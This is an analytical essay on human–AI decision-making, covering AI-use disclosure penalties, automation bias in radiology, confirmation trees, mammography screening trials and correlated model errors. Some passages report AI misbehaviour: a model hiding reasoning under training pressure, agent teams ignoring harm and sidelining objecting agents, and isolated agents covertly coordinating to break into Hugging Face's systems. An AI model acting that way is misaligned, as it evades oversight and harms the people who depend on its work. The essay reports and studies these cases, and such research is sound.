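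Organizations can give warnings influence by agreeing on their consequences in advance. Many internet companies set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate in a service over a given period. Once the service exceeds this budget, engineers can delay new features. Senior managers can overrule them but must then go through a formal review. A hospital could similarly suspend an AI tool after a set number of serious errors. If staff depend on the tool, however, that rule gives them a reason not to report the error that would trigger a suspension, so the hospital would also need to count errors independently.

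These cases are persuasive partly because we know how they ended. Researchers choose disasters and then look for ignored warnings, but they seldom count the organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm. The cases therefore show how warnings can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how much a different culture would have reduced the risk.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

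Admitting to using AI at work can make others think less of a person, much as admitting a mistake can. In four experiments with a total of 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*) found that people who use AI at work expect others to rate them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do. These judgements also affected how people assessed job candidates.

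Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted relying on AI (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, University of Arizona, 2025). Their 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 people, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust could fall even further when someone else exposed the AI use. One reason they suggest for the loss of trust is that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking.

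Admitting AI use may therefore preserve more trust than hiding it only if exposure is fairly likely. Suppose trust in someone falls by 10 points if they admit using AI and by 25 if they are caught hiding it. Hiding it loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could enforce disclosure with AI detectors, which would raise that chance. But a detector that flags ordinary human writing could cause the larger loss of trust for people who have hidden nothing.

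When people hide their AI use, their colleagues can't check the work properly. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot wrote a market summary might look up every source, in case some don't exist. If the reviewer thinks a trusted colleague wrote it, they may think a quick look at the argument is enough. A manager may also ask two people for independent estimates without knowing that both copied their answers from the same model.

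Hiding AI use also stops people from warning each other about the model's mistakes. Anita Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals deal with missing supplies, wrong information and other everyday failures. The nurses worked around 93% of these failures without alerting anyone who might have prevented a repeat. Someone who secretly uses AI has even less reason to speak up, because a warning would reveal the secret. Penalising disclosure teaches people to leave things out, much as pressure on a model's written reasoning seems to have taught the model to do in Google's training run.

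It is unclear whether the penalty has faded as AI use has spread. Both sets of results appeared in May 2025, and neither compares one year with another. The penalty may have faded somewhat, since colleagues learn little from an admission if they already assume that everyone uses AI. But Schilke and Reimann found that a positive view of technology reduced the penalty only slightly. Repeating one of the experiments now with the same wording would be a fairly cheap way to find out. In the meantime, managers can make disclosure routine by saying how they use AI themselves and asking everyone the same question about every piece of work, so that answering it doesn't single anyone out.

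### Psychological safety and AI adoption

If people fear looking incompetent, they may avoid AI altogether. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI in their work. Each extra point of psychological safety on a five-point scale went with 30% higher odds of using AI (95% confidence interval 13% to 49%). For an employee with a 56% chance of using AI, that would mean a rise to about 62%. But a whole point is a large difference on this scale. One standard deviation was only 0.61 points, which corresponds to a rise of about four percentage points. That is a modest effect, given that the paper's subtitle calls psychological safety "the Key to AI Transformation".

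Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long ago they had started. Reich and colleagues suggest that once people have tried a tool, its usefulness and their habits matter more. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure usefulness.

The survey also can't show that psychological safety caused anyone to adopt AI. Good managers may both make people feel safe and arrange training in AI. People who have learned a new tool with helpful colleagues may feel safer as a result. As in the hospital problem, reporting may also differ: employees who feel unsafe may be less willing to say in a workplace survey that they use AI, which could explain part of the difference in reported adoption.

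A firm could test cause and effect by randomly assigning some managers to invite questions and discuss the mistakes they have made using AI, then comparing their teams with the others. Counting how many planted errors each team reports would be more informative than counting AI users, since using AI more doesn't mean using it well.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now also work in teams, with one dividing up a task and others doing the parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

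The instructions called for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000. Nobody could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445.

The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

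In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract views while avoiding misinformation, which tended to be more popular. Here the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points with the other four models. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, with all five models combined. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

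| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

One of the coders served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Having a lead worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. Combining the lead with a written specification was most reliable. The group chat helped some models but not others. Peer review among the agents did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

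A higher score did not necessarily mean better software, because a program can catch every sepsis case by treating everyone, at $4,000 per person. The successful arrangements mostly moved teams towards safety and away from saving money. This is an improvement if one takes the single agent's choice as the standard, as the researchers did.

### Checking less and passing problems on

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams tested less often than single agents. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

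On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for most of the gap. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. On the news task it fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, so something else must explain most of that gap. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations.

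An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes in more detail how objections disappear. In simulated consulting firms, some agents raised ethical concerns about a proposal. Others ignored their emails and then left those agents off later emails. In a software team, one agent proposed a plan that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved the plan despite having written a more balanced program itself.

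Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing who had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics and single agents' proposals 0.72. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, however, the gap between teams and single agents nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks, though it stayed the same on the news task. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, none of them Anthropic's newest.

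### How far human responsibility carries over

The comparison with people goes back to an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, in which students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. If five people in the second situation acted independently, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, so the victim would be hardly any worse off than with a single witness. The AI teams did worse than this, since teams of nine agents tested their programs less often than one agent working alone, even though a test by any member counted.

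The causes may also differ. People in a crowd may fear embarrassment or assume that someone else has already acted. An agent told to write one part of a program may just be following its instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, but assigning safety to one of them sometimes did. That looks more like a gap in the instructions than a lack of psychological safety. But models can also hide their disagreement from a group, as they did in the discussion experiments, so a clear division of duties won't solve every problem.

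Agents can also develop norms that nobody gave them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To know a team's norms, people therefore have to read the agents' messages to each other as well as their instructions.

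Human responsibility also depends on lasting consequences. Törnberg notes that reputation helps keep people cooperative, while an AI agent can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. Making an agent the safety lead may change what it does, but a hospital can't hold that agent to account for a missed case of sepsis. Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest with identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents, supported by records of what each agent did.

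People who are held responsible for an AI system's work need real control over it, whether or not they are legally liable. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. After an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. A manager is in much the same position if they sign off on the work of nine AI agents without time to test the finished program or authority to delay its release.

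## Who judges first and who settles disagreements

A manager with the time and authority to overrule an AI may still fail to do so, because seeing its answer can change how they interpret the case. Results therefore depend on whether people judge before or after the AI, and on who decides when the two disagree.

### When the AI's answer comes first

The best-known experiment on this dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, gives these figures for how often the radiologists'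 own ratings were correct:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment is a poor guide to the harm in a real clinic, though, because a 30% error rate is far higher than that of the systems hospitals use. If suggestions were wrong in 3% of cases, a fall of 37 percentage points in the experts' accuracy on those cases would lower their overall accuracy by about one point. No patient depended on the ratings either, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

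An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it is more convincing than its size suggests because it compared the same readers with and without the AI.

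People may be as vulnerable to bad advice from other people as from AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Newer trials have used language models. In one, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. One randomly chosen group received advice from the model with deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the other group received the model's unmodified advice. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

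In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only a random selection of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

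The second figure is important because it shows how often doctors make the AI's mistake by themselves. Someone who saw only the 55.8% would greatly overestimate how many doctors the AI had misled. Help from the AI was also worth having overall. Doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. (One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.)

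### The hybrid confirmation tree

A designer can keep the AI's answer from influencing people by not showing it to them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way to do this for yes-or-no questions.

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

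Suppose people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The procedure can then reach the right answer in three ways:

| First person | AI | Second person | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not consulted | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.75 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 8.44% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 15.94% |

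These add up to 88.1%. If each person's accuracy is h and the AI's is a, the general formula is

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah = h² + 2ah(1 − h).

The first person and the AI disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 32.5% of cases. Each case therefore takes 1.325 human judgements on average.

Replacing the AI with another person turns the procedure into a majority vote of three people. Putting h in place of a in the formula gives an accuracy of 84.4%, so the tree beats the majority vote whenever the AI is more accurate than one person. The tree also takes 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote, which takes 2.375 per case even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

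The tree is still wrong in 11.9% of cases. In 3.75% of all cases, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, so nobody looks again. In the other 8.1%, the second person settles the disagreement wrongly. An organisation can reduce this second kind of error by having its best people settle disagreements. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to 93% while seeing only about a third of the cases. The real gain would probably be smaller, because cases that cause disagreement tend to be harder.

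The designer can also choose which kind of error to avoid. Most models produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. If that threshold is so low that the AI's answer is always yes, a yes from either person decides the case, and if it is so high that the answer is always no, both people have to say yes. Thresholds in between give intermediate results. A cancer screening programme can therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer tumours, while an investor can accept more missed opportunities to make fewer bad investments.

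### When the AI does better alone

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people oppose it, and those departures have to be right more often than wrong for the tree to do better. If mistakes are independent, this requires h²(1 − a) to be greater than (1 − h)²a, which is the same as

a/(1 − a) < (h/(1 − h))².

The combination does better than the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. Someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and the square of that is 9 to 1, so the AI does better alone once its accuracy passes 90%. This limit is 69% when people are right 60% of the time and 98.8% when they are right 90% of the time.

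Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing collections of human and AI judgements. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the tree was than a majority vote of three people.

| Judgement | Cases | People | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
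| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it beat even majorities of 15 people. However, the AI alone beat the tree in all six collections, even for rearrests, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person. Two people who both opposed the AI must therefore have been wrong more often than right, partly because people's mistakes overlap. The tree's gains over human majorities came from adding the AI, a more accurate judge.

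Berger and colleagues recommend the tree for decisions in which law, ethics or public trust requires human involvement. At least one person reaches each final answer without seeing the AI's. On this evidence, the safeguard reduces accuracy somewhat, and an organisation can measure the loss by checking who was right each time two people disagreed with the AI.

The people and models in these tests had answered separately, and the researchers combined their recorded answers by computer, so nobody worked in a tree. In practice, the second judge might know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which could change how they approach the case. The first judge might also take less care because the AI provides a check.

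### Why people use advice badly

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and one person decides. It used ten collections with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies and spotting false headlines. The results for AI advice came from decisions people actually made with it in the original experiments, whereas the tree's results again came from recombining recorded answers.

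The tree was more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 on average, though in four the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The comparison also favours the tree somewhat, because it used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. An employer could use that time for something else, such as letting the advised person work more slowly.

Nearly all the difference came from cases in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong, and in about 13 the person was right and the AI wrong. The table shows how advised people and the tree's second judges handled these conflicts. The second judges had not seen the AI's answer, so for them "sided with the AI" means only that they gave the same answer.

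| | Advised people | Second judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Right answers in these 34 cases | about 17.5 | about 21 |

Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a real signal from background noise. It separates two possible problems. People may be unable to distinguish good advice from bad, or they may be too willing or too reluctant to take any advice at all. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that people accept, and F the share of wrong opposing advice. The two measures are

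d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell good advice from bad, and higher values mean they can do so better. A positive c means that they are reluctant to take advice.

The people who received advice had a hit rate (H) of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.20. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means they were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to accept advice at all. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of advice to both problems.

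The same calculation for the second judges suggests that reluctance mattered more. Their d′ was about 0.48, hardly better, but their c was about −0.31. They agreed with the AI much more often, which helped because the AI was right in 21 of the 34 conflicts. Always accepting the AI's answer would also have given 21 right answers. These are averages over very different tasks, so we can't tell from them what would work best in each one.

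The remedy would clearly differ between two of the tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, and the AI 87%. They could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice, since their own judgments added almost nothing. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their willingness to take advice was already about right. To match or beat the tree there, they would have needed to get much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

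The reluctance seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed bad suggestions far too readily. The order of judging may explain part of the difference. In six of the ten collections, people had already judged the same cases without the AI, sometimes only moments before, and may have been unwilling to change their minds. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the scan and had no earlier answer to defend. People who can't tell good advice from bad may therefore accept too much of it when they see it with the case, and too little when they have already judged the case themselves.

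The choice of second judge made a large difference. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With a second judge from the top third, the tree was about 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, depending on the first judge's ability. With one from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice. An organisation that gives the second job to whoever is free could lose the benefit entirely.

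### Written first judgements, pauses and explanations

Many organisations can't spare a second person, so researchers have looked for ways to help one person use advice better. One option is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians first recorded their own diagnosis, then answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a final time after reading the model's reasoning.

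The model's help made less experienced physicians more accurate but had no significant effect on specialists. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve or got worse. Writing an answer first doesn't stop people from replacing it with a worse one. It can also make them too reluctant to change their answer when the AI is more accurate. In the trial of 70 doctors described earlier, those who judged first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. A written first answer is more dependable as a record, which an organisation can use to check how often the AI's advice improves decisions and how often it makes them worse.

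Another option is to make people wait or take an extra step before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in 2021 that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. But a pause gives people no new information about the case, so it should mainly help people who know enough to find the error with more thought.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Beyond AI advice* also covered 16 experimental conditions in which the AI gave explanations, and reports that the tree was more accurate in 11 of them. That count overstates the tree's advantage. In three of the 11, people saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, so they received no real advice. In seven others, the interval for the difference included zero. The tree clearly beat explained advice only in the remaining condition, in which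 dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer. Explained advice clearly beat the tree in two conditions, both with the fake hotel reviews.

The form of an AI's explanation can matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

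| What the radiologist saw | Gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. The ranges in that column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, and for the list of five they refer to its first diagnosis.

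Part of the gain may instead have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the three outputs were all correct or all wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. But that analysis left out many of the cases where help mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether better advice explains part of the gain.

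An explanation is probably most useful when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem again. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for courts reviewing debt lawsuits in which the defendant hasn't responded (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Staff lawyers in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements. The assistant states whether each requirement is met and highlights the passage that supports its answer.

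In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The study had no group that received the same advice without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. Citations help less when the AI has overlooked a document, because it has no passage to cite.

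### Mammography screening in practice

Breast screening is a natural place to try these arrangements, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study read scans without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This resembles the confirmation tree, except that the people making the final decision could discuss it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many, which also met the study's standard for being no worse.

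The largest randomised trial tested having AI assess scans before radiologists read them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 Swedish women screened in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

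About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to one radiologist each and the rest to two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction the trial measured.

This rule risks giving less human attention to cancers with low scores. In a separate set of past scans, the version of the software used in the trial gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. At that rate, about one in eight such cancers would go to a single reader, who might also find the low score reassuring. A newer version gave 93.5% a score of 10.

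Despite this risk, the AI group did better on most measures:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists could see the AI's output, as in the experiment with planted errors, but real software makes far fewer mistakes than the fictional product did. The trial compared two complete procedures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from the help with detection. It also had no group in which radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's output.

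Cancers that appear between screenings matter because an earlier reading missed some of them. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the difference as a reduction that AI achieved. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly succeeded. That result is valuable even if the true reduction is zero, because the procedure saves nearly half the readings.

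The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Adding the first two rows of the table gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms after follow-up ended, and finding those early may have helped, but others might never have caused any harm.

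Screening found a larger share of invasive cancers, but not of cancers still confined to where they began. This is mildly reassuring because the confined ones are more likely to be harmless. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

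## Errors that people and AI models share

A second judge, whether a person or an AI, can correct only the mistakes that it does not share with the first. When judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and adding more such judges soon stops helping.

This is easiest to work out for averages. Suppose N judges have errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance of one judge. For independent judges that fraction is 1/N, so the group is worth this many independent judges:

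effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

With a correlation r of 0.68, ten judges are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.46, and no group can be equivalent to more than 1/r, which here is 1.47.

The formula does not account for a bias that is the same in every case, because correlation only measures whether errors vary together around their averages. It therefore counts ten planners who share such a bias, but are otherwise independent, as ten independent judges.

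The correlation alone is also not enough to predict how a vote will turn out. In the next table, two panels of three judges each answer four yes-or-no questions.

| | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and B | A |
| Question 3 | A and C | B |
| Question 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so any two judges' errors are uncorrelated. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first panel and one in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that error rates and pairwise correlations can't determine how often all members of a group of three or more fail at once.

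### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

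Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had misunderstood the geometry in the same way, and Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification caused these shared failures. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method may still work, but less well than it would if the versions failed independently.

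*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written by different companies' agents, or in different languages, often failed on the same inputs.

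Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The published totals imply that the others failed 416 tests on average, and none failed more than 419. Voting therefore removed the mistakes that one program made alone, even those of a program that failed 10,469 times, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

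*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

### Measuring how alike models' mistakes are

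Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to allow for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard with four options per question, pairs of the 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

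Random choice is a low baseline for how often wrong answers match, because some wrong options appeal to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They use the wrong answers that other models gave to a question to estimate how often two wrong answers to it would match.

Kim and colleagues also found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to have chosen the same wrong answer, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company or shared a design. The questions may explain part of this, because those that two strong models both miss may have unusually tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

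*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Its measure works like Cohen's kappa, but with this expected agreement in place of chance agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is 0.42. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, expected agreement is 81%, so the same 80% agreement gives −0.07. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

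Forecasts are probabilities, so their errors need a different measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of these models, each from a different company, had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula above, though Spiro gives 1.3.

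Correlation doesn't depend on the average size of the errors, so two models don't get a high correlation just because both are accurate or both lean towards yes. But the outcome is part of every forecaster's error, so errors can be highly correlated even when forecasters share no misconception. Suppose two people forecast events that each have a 50% chance of happening, and their forecasts scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each person's scatter adds only 0.01, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

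Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, a range from earlier research, but the human forecasters' errors on the same questions would have been a better comparison. The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

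Estimating quantities with known answers largely avoids this problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), estimates from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates. The models erred in the same direction on the same items, even after accounting for a shared tendency that varied with the size of the answer.

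### Models that grade other models

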